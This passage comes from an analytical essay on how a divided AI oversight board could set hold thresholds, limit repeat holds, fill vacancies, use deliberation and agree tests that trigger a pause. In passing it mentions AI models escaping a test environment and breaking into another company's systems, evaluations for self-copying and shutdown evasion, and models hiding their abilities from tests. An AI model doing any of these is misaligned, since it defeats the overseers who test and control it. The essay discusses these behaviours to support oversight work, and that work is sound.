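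3. Five votes extend it by 60 days.
4. Otherwise it lapses on day 21, and the company can go ahead.

| Step | Votes | The cautious four | The sceptical three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start a hold | 3 | can do it alone | can do it alone |
| End it early | 7 | need both swing members and one sceptic | need both swing members and two cautious members |
| Extend it | 5 | need one swing member | need both swing members |

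The three members who start a hold are guaranteed 21 days, because the other six are one vote short of ending it. To block the model for longer, they need to persuade two more members. The sceptics will rarely want to hold a model, so the rule is less even-handed than it looks in the table. The charter could balance this by also letting any three members delay a new restriction for 21 days.

The case for such a low threshold is that a short hold gives up much less benefit than a permanent one. If the loss is 200 times the benefit B, as in the earlier example, a permanent hold breaks even when the probability of that loss, p, is 0.5%. Suppose the model would deliver its benefit evenly over 700 days before a better one replaces it. A 21-day hold then gives up 3% of B. If the investigation has a 50% chance of finding a real danger, the hold is worthwhile when p × 0.5 × 200B exceeds 0.03B, or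 when p is above 0.03%.

The two swing members put p at 0.5%, so on these figures they should vote for a short hold themselves. The three-member rule is useful mainly when there is no time to persuade them. A dangerous internal test may cause harm before nine part-time members can meet, but three members can sign a statement within an hour.

Intelsat, the international satellite organisation, once had a similar rule. According to Forethought, important decisions needed the US votes plus 12.5% of the total, which required some European support. After 60 days the extra share fell to 8.5%, which could be reached without European support. The Europeans could therefore delay a decision that the United States wanted, but not stop it.

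A company could defeat a 21-day hold by withholding the evidence until day 22. The clock should stop while the company is late with any document the signers have requested. The signers should have to list all the documents they want on the first day, because otherwise they could keep the clock stopped by asking for more.

The three-member rule should cover only pauses, never a step like publishing a model's weights.

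### False alarms

Requiring three signatures screens out many mistakes. Suppose each member has a 50% chance of noticing that a dangerous model is dangerous and a 10% chance of wrongly raising the alarm about a safe one. If they judge independently, the results are:

| Members needed to start a hold | Dangerous models held | Safe models held |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99.8% | 61% |
| 3 | 91% | 5% |
| 5 | 50% | 0.1% |

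Most holds will still turn out to be unnecessary. If one model in 200 is dangerous, about 92% of the holds that three members start will be on safe models. Members who expect every hold to uncover a danger will soon decide the power is useless.

But even a sceptic has a reason to accept the rule. At least three members will raise the alarm about 17 times as often for a dangerous model as for a safe one (91% of the time against 5.3%). A sceptic who put the chance of catastrophe at 0.01% should therefore raise it to about 0.17% when at least three members raise the alarm. That is too low to justify a permanent hold, but well above the 0.03% that justifies a 21-day hold.

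Members of a faction may not judge independently. If the four cautious members always raise the alarm together, they will do so for 50% of dangerous models and 10% of safe ones. Their alarm should then raise the sceptic's estimate only fivefold, to 0.05%, which is barely enough. If they hold every model, he learns nothing from a hold and his estimate stays at 0.01%, so by his own figures he should want to abolish the power.

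A limit on how often each member can sign would help. Raising the number of required signatures would not solve the problem, because the faction could still gather four, and requiring five, a majority, would defeat the purpose of the rule.

### Repeated holds

Without a limit on repeat holds, the cautious members could start a new hold each time the old one lapsed. Seventeen holds in a row would keep a model off the market for almost a year, so the three signatures would amount to a veto.

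If each member can sign only once per model, the four cautious members can start only one hold by themselves, because a hold takes three signatures. The member who did not sign would need two colleagues from outside the faction to start another. With two signatures each, the four could start two holds and delay the model for 42 days.

Limiting signatures per model gives people a reason to argue over what counts as a new model, since a small update might give everyone a fresh signature. But a yearly limit is worse, because the company could announce a mildly worrying model in January to get members to use up their signatures, then release a more dangerous one in February. A per-model limit is safer if the charter defines a new model as any version that needs its own safety tests.

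The body could also return the signatures used for a hold whenever five members vote to extend it. Members would then lose signatures only when they raise concerns that too few others find convincing. Like any majority vote, this rule favors whichever faction is closer to the swing members.

Even a single hold gives its signers some bargaining power. Three members could threaten to start one just before a launch unless the company gave them something unrelated, much as the founders of TransPerfect blocked each other's projects. The signed statement makes this harder because they would have to describe a worry about the model and the evidence that would settle it. If the company knows that a hold is possible, it can also leave 21 days between finishing a model and announcing a launch date.

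### A faction that blocks appointments

The collapse of the WTO's Appellate Body shows the risk of making a hold depend on a particular official. Suppose an independent investigator has to report before a hold can end, and appointing one takes seven votes. Either faction can then keep the post empty. The cautious members could do so to make every 21-day hold permanent. If holds instead expired after 21 days even without a report, the sceptics could keep the post empty to prevent any investigation.

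The safest remedy is to end the hold on a fixed date whether or not the investigator has reported, extending it only to make up for time lost because the company withheld documents. The cautious faction then gains nothing from leaving the investigator's post vacant. To stop the sceptics from benefiting from a vacancy, the charter could keep the old investigator in office until a successor arrives and let any three members choose a temporary one if the post is empty. The temporary investigator might favor the members who chose her, but she would only collect evidence, and the full body would still vote on any other extension.

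Empty seats on the body itself can make a hold harder to extend. If both swing members and one cautious member leave, three cautious members and three sceptics remain. The cautious members can still start a hold, but extending it takes five votes, so they need two sceptics to join them. The sceptics could keep this advantage by refusing to approve new members.

A reserve list would make it harder for a faction to keep a seat empty. The EU's scientific panel has a list of qualified applicants whom the Commission did not appoint but can draw on for replacements. An AI oversight body could approve its own list in order of priority before any dispute and let the next person take a vacant seat automatically after 30 days. Seven votes could reject a name, to guard against unsuitable candidates, but the seat should then go to the next person on the list. The list has to be long enough that a faction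 cannot exhaust it, and someone other than the current majority should renew it.

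## What deliberation changes when members disagree about AI risk

Every rule discussed so far takes the members' opinions as given. If a body's cautious and sceptical members could reach agreement through discussion, its threshold would matter much less. In April and May 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute tested whether discussion has this effect by paying people on both sides to argue with each other for eight weeks.

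### Eight weeks of argument

*Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues) describes the project, which had 22 participants. Eleven were sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, who had put the chance of human extinction from AI by 2100 below 1% in an earlier tournament. The other eleven, the "concerned" group, were AI safety researchers and generalists whom the organisers expected to put the chance of an existential catastrophe above 10%. The study defined an existential catastrophe as extinction or a collapse that kept humanity below a million people or $1 trillion in yearly output for a million years.

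Sceptics and concerned participants debated on an online forum, and every two weeks each participant had a video call with someone from the other group. On the calls they had to summarise each other's views and then look for "cruxes", questions whose answers would be known by 2030 and would change their estimates. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31.

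| Estimated chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Sceptics, median | 0.10% | 0.12% |
| Sceptics, mean | 0.54% | 0.46% |
| Concerned, median | 25% | 20% |
| Concerned, mean | 28.4% | 23.8% |

The median estimates of the concerned participants and the sceptics started 250 times apart and ended about 170 times apart. Discussion may not have caused even that narrowing. Six concerned participants lowered their estimates, but three of them said they did so because politicians and the public were taking AI risk more seriously after the release of GPT-4. The sceptics' median rose while their mean fell, so they did not clearly move in either direction.

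Misunderstanding doesn't explain much of the gap, because each group could summarise most of the other's arguments in a way the other would have recognised. The notable exception was the concerned group's argument that survival requires many things to go right, which the sceptics left out of their summaries.

Some readers thought the result counted against the concerned group. One commenter on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* wrote that an argument that fails to persuade people with good forecasting records is probably weak. But superforecasters earned those records mostly on geopolitical questions that resolved within two years, and they have done badly on AI. In the earlier tournament they expected an AI to win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2035, while the experts expected it in 2030. AI systems reached that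 standard in July 2025. You On AI Field Guide's *Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* reports a September 2025 follow-up, which found that the superforecasters had given only a 9.7% probability to AI benchmark results that then occurred. The experts had also expected slower progress. The superforecasters' record on AI weakens the sceptics' claim to deference, but it doesn't show who is right about 2100.

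For an oversight body, the people in each group whose estimates are closest to the other group's may matter more than the medians. By the end, the most worried sceptic put the risk at 2%, and the least worried member of the concerned group put it at 2.4%. Those two could probably agree on a policy, and on a real board they might cast the deciding votes.

### What would change their minds

The participants and organisers came up with about 250 possible cruxes and made forecasts on the most promising ones. The table gives each group's median answers for five of them:

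| Event by 2030 | Concerned: chance it happens | Concerned: risk if it does | Sceptics: chance it happens | Sceptics: risk if it does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An evaluator such as METR finds that AI can copy itself, acquire resources and evade shutdown | 25% | 25% | 1% | 1% |
| Experts chosen by the concerned group accept a theoretical solution to alignment | 5% | 2% | 5% | 0.10% |
| Three of five named alignment researchers halve their risk estimates | 20% | 6% | 3% | 0.10% |
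| The median superforecaster puts extinction risk at 5% or more | 30% | 28% | 5% | 1% |
| The US economy grows by at least 4% a year | 25% | 25% | 10% | 0.10% |

The question about evaluators was one of the best at reducing the disagreement between the groups, but the organisers calculated that learning the answer would close only about 5% of the gap. Most of the other questions mattered to only one group. For example, a solution to alignment would cut the concerned group's estimate from 25% to 2% but would not change the sceptics' estimate. A board that spends its whole research budget on alignment theory would therefore inform only some of its members.

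For both groups, the most informative question was whether people they already trusted would change their minds. This suggests choosing witnesses whom members trust and who have changed their minds. Cautious board members will learn more from a safety researcher who has come to think a model is safe than from a sceptic, and sceptical members will learn more from a forecaster who has recently become worried.

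The two groups were much closer on longer-term questions. Both thought AI would probably outperform humans at nearly all economically relevant thinking by 2100. The concerned group put the chance of some very bad outcome from AI over the next thousand years at 40%, and the sceptics put it at 30%. They disagreed mostly about timing. The median concerned participant expected AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future in 2045, and the median sceptic in 2450.

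*Why They Disagree* (2025) reached a similar conclusion by analysing what prominent optimists and pessimists said about AI on a popular podcast. It found that they differed mainly over causes and forecasts, and much less over morals. That is mildly encouraging, since evidence can in principle settle a forecast, but a body that must vote on a release this month can't wait decades for that evidence.

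### Where "AI 2027" and "AI as Normal Technology" agree

Two widely read essays from April 2025 make the same disagreement public. "AI 2027" says AI will probably transform the world radically within about a decade. "AI as Normal Technology", by Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, predicts that its effects will arrive gradually, as those of electricity and the internet did. In July 2025, members of both teams attended a two-day workshop, where they looked for strong disagreements about the next few years and, to their surprise, found none.

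In *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, Kapoor, Narayanan and colleagues (2025) list eleven points of agreement, several of which are policies. They agree that nobody has solved alignment, so people should treat every AI system as possibly misaligned and keep it away from critical systems. They also agree that independent auditors should evaluate the most advanced models during training as well as at the end, that whistleblowers need stronger protection, and that governments should watch for companies that secretly use AI to improve AI rapidly.

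A nine-member body with the same split could probably adopt most of this list unanimously, and it would be a mistake to delay these measures until the members agree about catastrophe. The drafting method is also worth copying. Nicholas Carlini, a researcher who had written neither essay, brought the group together and wrote the first draft, which the others revised until everyone accepted it.

But the eleven points do not cover when a company should hold back a finished model or stop training one, the decisions on which a divided body is most likely to deadlock. The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* lists six claims that the "AI 2027" side still rejects. One is that people can manage the risk by controlling AI systems without aligning them. Another is that policymakers can treat "speculative" risks as a separate, low-priority category, which is close to the dispute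 over the burden of proof.

Shared forecasts can also be wrong. The statement, published in Asterisk in November 2025, said that AI would probably still be unable to discover new science independently in early 2029. Within a year, AI systems were proving long-open mathematical conjectures. An oversight body should therefore keep checking the assumptions both factions share, because no member has a reason to challenge them.

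### Agreeing on the scale but not the answer

Deliberation can help a body choose even if nobody's favorite option changes. The evidence comes from Deliberative Polls, in which a random sample of the public spends a weekend on one or two issues. Participants read a balanced briefing, talk in small groups with neutral moderators and question competing experts. They fill in the same private questionnaire before and after.

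List, Luskin and colleagues (2013), in *Deliberation, Single-Peakedness, and the Possibility of Meaningful Democracy*, studied nine of these polls. The polls had 132 to 343 participants each and covered 13 issues, from electricity supply in Texas to the British monarchy. For each issue, the researchers looked for the scale that fitted the most people's rankings, just as the months of testing fitted the nine members' preferences earlier. If everyone's ranking fits the same scale, voting cycles are impossible.

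On average, the share of participants whose rankings fitted the best scale rose by 10 percentage points. It rose from 52% to 80% on the question of whether towns around New Haven should share property-tax revenue. But on nine of the 13 issues, participants' first choices did not become more concentrated on the same options.

This could help the body that had to choose between releasing a model, keeping it for internal use and shelving it. The four cautious members ranked internal use last because outsiders could not watch for problems, which created a cycle. Suppose the company offers to let outside inspectors monitor internal use, and discussion convinces the four that this would work. They still want to shelve the model, but internal use is now their second choice. Everyone's ranking then fits a scale that runs from shelving through internal use to release. Internal use still beats shelving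 and now also beats release, by six votes to three, so the cycle is gone.

A board of AI specialists should expect less improvement than the Texans achieved, because AI specialists have been arguing about catastrophe for years. On the three issues that the public had already argued about at length, the average change was slightly negative. Learning still made a difference on these issues. The share of participants fitting the scale rose by 8 points among those who scored well on a factual quiz at the end and fell by 11 points among the others. New information, such as test results the members haven't seen, is therefore likely to help more than repeating familiar arguments.

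The political theorists John Dryzek and Simon Niemeyer described a broader version of this, which they called meta-consensus, in 2006. People who disagree about what to do can still accept that the other side's values are legitimate, that its factual beliefs are credible enough to discuss, and that certain options are worth considering. On an AI body, a sceptic might accept that loss of control is worth testing for, and a cautious colleague might accept that delaying a medical model leads to deaths. Participants in the forecasting project partly reached this kind of agreement. One sceptic wrote that a 1% chance of AI killing 60% of humanity should lead to the same policy as a 25% chance, since both were "too damn high".

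Agreement of this kind is more demanding than it seems. A member who thinks the main danger of AI is discrimination would have to accept a scale that runs from release to shelving, and may feel she has lost the argument before it starts. If several members share her view, the body should vote separately on discrimination instead of putting both problems on one scale.

### When discussion drives people apart

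The legal scholar Cass Sunstein is the best-known critic of the idea that discussion brings people together. He popularised research on group polarisation, the tendency of like-minded people to become more extreme after talking to each other. In 2005 he, David Schkade and Reid Hastie put about 60 people in Colorado into ten groups, some from liberal Boulder and others from conservative Colorado Springs, to discuss a climate treaty, affirmative action and same-sex civil unions. Most of the liberal groups became more liberal, most of the conservative ones became more conservative, and members of each group ended up with more similar views.

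A group that leans one way probably moves further in that direction partly because its members hear mostly arguments for that side and partly because they want to look good to each other. Both would happen if the four cautious members of a nine-member body met for dinner the night before a vote. They might arrive estimating the risk at 10% and leave estimating it at 20%, without having learned anything about the model.

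Mixed groups with balanced information seem to avoid most polarisation. In *Deliberative Distortions?*, Luskin, Sood and colleagues found no strong or regular tendency towards it in the small groups at Deliberative Polls. None of the concerned participants in the forecasting project, who had spent much of their time talking to sceptics, became more worried either.

A body can require its members to write down their estimates privately before any discussion, though it can't stop them from meeting over dinner. It can also divide the nine members into three groups of three, each with at least one cautious member and one sceptic, and have the groups go through the test results before the full meeting.

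### An AI mediator

Google DeepMind has tested whether a machine can run the discussion. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024), in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, built a system called the Habermas Machine, after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, and tried it on 5,734 people in the UK. Most worked in groups of about five on questions such as whether to lower the voting age:

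1. Each participant privately writes a short opinion.
2. A language model drafts many possible group statements.
3. A second model predicts how each participant would rank the drafts, and a simulated election picks the best ones.
4. Participants rank these and privately criticise the winner.
5. The system writes revised statements, and participants rank them again.

Participants preferred the machine's statement to a human mediator's 56% of the time. The mediators were ordinary participants with some training and the promise of a bonus, so this doesn't show that people would prefer the machine's statement to a professional's.

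People's own opinions also moved after mediation. The researchers measured agreement as the gap between the two sides, so a group split 80% to 20% scores 60 points. Agreement rose by about eight points on average. In one set of experiments, the share of unanimous groups rose from 22.8% to 38.6%. Agreement did not change when people only read each other's opinions.

Minorities made up 29% of their groups on average. The machine gave them 29% of the weight in its first statements and 36% after the round of criticism, so it did not simply side with the majority.

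The team repeated the experiment with 200 people chosen to represent the UK, in an online citizens' assembly, where randomly selected people discuss public policy. Opinion shifted in a consistent direction on five of nine issues. Support for making it easier for asylum seekers to enter the country rose from 39% to 51%. Opinion on Brexit did not change, and a dispute about AI risk between committed factions is probably more like the dispute over Brexit.

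*Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) summarises an argument by Volpe that a system built to maximise agreement may conflict with real deliberation, in which people work out for themselves what they think. A statement that all nine members of a body can endorse may also be too vague to use. For example, members would probably all rank "The company should release the model only when it is safe" first, but still disagree about whether a particular model is safe enough to release.

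The same article reports Palomo Hernández's point that the system's targets, training data and method of counting all contain assumptions about what deliberation is for. The method of counting matters especially on a board. *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* (Tessler, Evans and colleagues, 2026) explains that designers could weigh all participants equally or consider only the person who objects most. The first is roughly a majority rule and the second is close to unanimity. Whoever configures the mediator therefore chooses a threshold, and the members may not notice.

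### Should an AI mediate the oversight of AI?

A body that oversees Google would have a reason not to use a mediator built by Google, because Google has a stake in the body's decisions. A rival's model would have the same problem, since the rival also has a stake in them.

The worry is more serious for members who think that an advanced model may pursue goals of its own, because they would be asking a model to write the statement on whether to restrict that model or its successors. Small choices of wording could matter, and nobody can fully inspect how the system made them. Tessler, Evans and colleagues acknowledge that this opacity can undermine the legitimacy of the result. They recommend building fairness into the design and monitoring the system continuously.

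The 2024 experiment found no evidence that the machine's own leanings had caused the shifts in opinion, which is reassuring about ordinary political bias. But the machine was built on Chinchilla, a 2022 language model far weaker than today's, and the questions did not concern its own future. Sceptical members might still be happy to use such a mediator. But if the cautious members don't trust it, it can't help the two sides agree, even if their suspicion is mistaken.

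The body may not need a machine to mediate. In the rounds where participants preferred the human mediator's statement, their opinions converged about as much as when they preferred the machine's. The researchers suggest that the benefit may come from having a mediator hear from each person privately and then draft a statement for everyone. A person can do that for nine members in an afternoon. The machine's main advantage is that it could serve hundreds of people at once, which a board doesn't need.

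### Agreeing in advance on what would trigger a pause

If discussion does not bring the members' probabilities together, they can still agree on what to do if a particular test comes out badly. This might work because the sceptics in the forecasting project distrusted long theoretical arguments but said they would respond to a demonstration. If an evaluator found that AI could copy itself, acquire resources and evade shutdown, the median sceptic's estimate would rise tenfold.

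Suppose that before testing a model, the nine-member body adopts a rule that the company must delay the release by 60 days if an outside evaluator finds all three abilities, and may otherwise go ahead. As before, the model would deliver its benefit B evenly over 700 days, so the delay would lose about 8.6% of B. Suppose also that the two factions give the same odds for this model as the project's participants gave for any AI by 2030.

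| | Cautious member | Sceptic |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a bad result | 25% | 1% |
| Expected cost of the rule | 2.1% of B | 0.09% of B |
| Chance of catastrophe before the test | 10% | 0.01% |

The sceptic expects the model to pass, so he thinks he is giving up almost nothing. His cautious colleague thinks the deal gives her a one-in-four chance of a pause she could not otherwise get. They can both accept it because they disagree about how likely the model is to pass, as two people do when they make a bet.

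The sceptic should also be willing to honor it. A tenfold rise takes his estimate from 0.01% to 0.1%, which is just above the 0.086% at which a 60-day delay becomes worthwhile, on the same assumptions as for the 21-day hold. His estimate would justify a delay of up to 70 days, but a permanent hold would require a risk of 0.5%. A cautious faction that insists on a year's pause is likely to get no trigger at all.

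The deal is harder on the cautious member if the model passes. In the project, a reassuring answer on this question would have lowered the concerned group's estimate only from 25% to about 23%. She would still think the release was a mistake, but would have to accept it. The deal makes sense for her if the company may release models by default and her faction can't find a fifth vote. If the release needs six votes, her faction can already block it, and the sceptics will have to offer more.

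No single test is likely to satisfy her. A solution to alignment would have cut the concerned group's estimate by a factor of about 12. The same cut would lower her estimate from 10% to 0.8%, still above the 0.5% at which she would vote for release.

### How triggers fail

Members can dispute the result. One of the project's questions was about published demonstrations of AI pursuing dangerous sub-goals. A concerned participant asked "Who's judging" and called his own forecast essentially meaningless without an answer. Rosenberg and colleagues add that people imagine different things when they read the same question. If the question is about an AI resisting shutdown, a worried person may picture one that defies a government, while a sceptic may picture a harmless technicality. When the result arrives, the sceptic may decide that it is only the technicality and that he need not raise his estimate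 after all.

The OpenAI models that escaped their test environment in 2026 show how much a rule's wording matters. They broke into another company's systems, which is alarming, but this might not have triggered a rule that requires an evaluator to confirm self-copying, acquiring resources and evading shutdown. A body could reduce disputes over wording by writing five or six imaginary test reports in advance and having members vote on which would trigger the rule. It should also assume that a capable model may recognise a test and hide what it can do, so a pass is weaker evidence than a failure.

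Companies can also move the threshold. In April 2025 OpenAI revised its safety framework to say that it might adjust its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. This is defensible, since holding back alone may achieve little, but it lets the least careful developer loosen everyone else's rules. An oversight body could require seven votes to change a trigger and apply any change only to models that have not yet begun testing.

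The most basic problem is that people abandon commitments when keeping them would mean a large loss. Before the test, the sceptic's expected loss from the rule is 0.09% of B. Once the model fails, it is 8.6%, about a hundred times as much. The company will be at its most persuasive that week, and some of the members who made the deal may have left. OpenAI and Microsoft kept their expert panel on artificial general intelligence for only six months. In 2025, Google removed its 2018 promise not to develop AI for weapons.

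A trigger is therefore worth little if the body must vote again to enforce it. The pause should start automatically when the evaluator reports, and cancelling it should take seven votes, as with the 21-day hold.

### Putting lasting disagreement on paper

The *International AI Safety Report* had to describe this disagreement without resolving it. Yoshua Bengio chaired the first full edition, which appeared in January 2025. About a hundred experts contributed, and 30 countries, the UN, the EU and the OECD nominated an advisory panel. The report describes expert views on whether people will lose control of AI within several years, without averaging them. Some experts find this implausible, others think it likely, and a third group considers it fairly unlikely but serious enough to deserve attention.

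Reporting the disagreement is more useful than giving a middle figure that hardly anyone believes. Experts who disagree can sign the same document, and readers can see that a confident claim from either side does not represent the whole field. The report could stop at describing the disagreement because it makes no policy recommendations. It does not say how many experts hold each view, so readers can't tell a lone dissenter from half the panel.

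Meta's Oversight Board publishes minority views without names, but a nine-member AI body could be more exact and publish nine estimates, each with the member's reasons and the finding that would change her mind. Members should submit their estimates before the discussion, and the body should publish them after the vote, so that nobody has to defend a number in public while still making up her mind. Publishing them would also let people check the members' judgment later. Most of the forecasting project's questions will have answers in 2030, and a board that records its own forecasts now could find out by then which members forecast more accurately.
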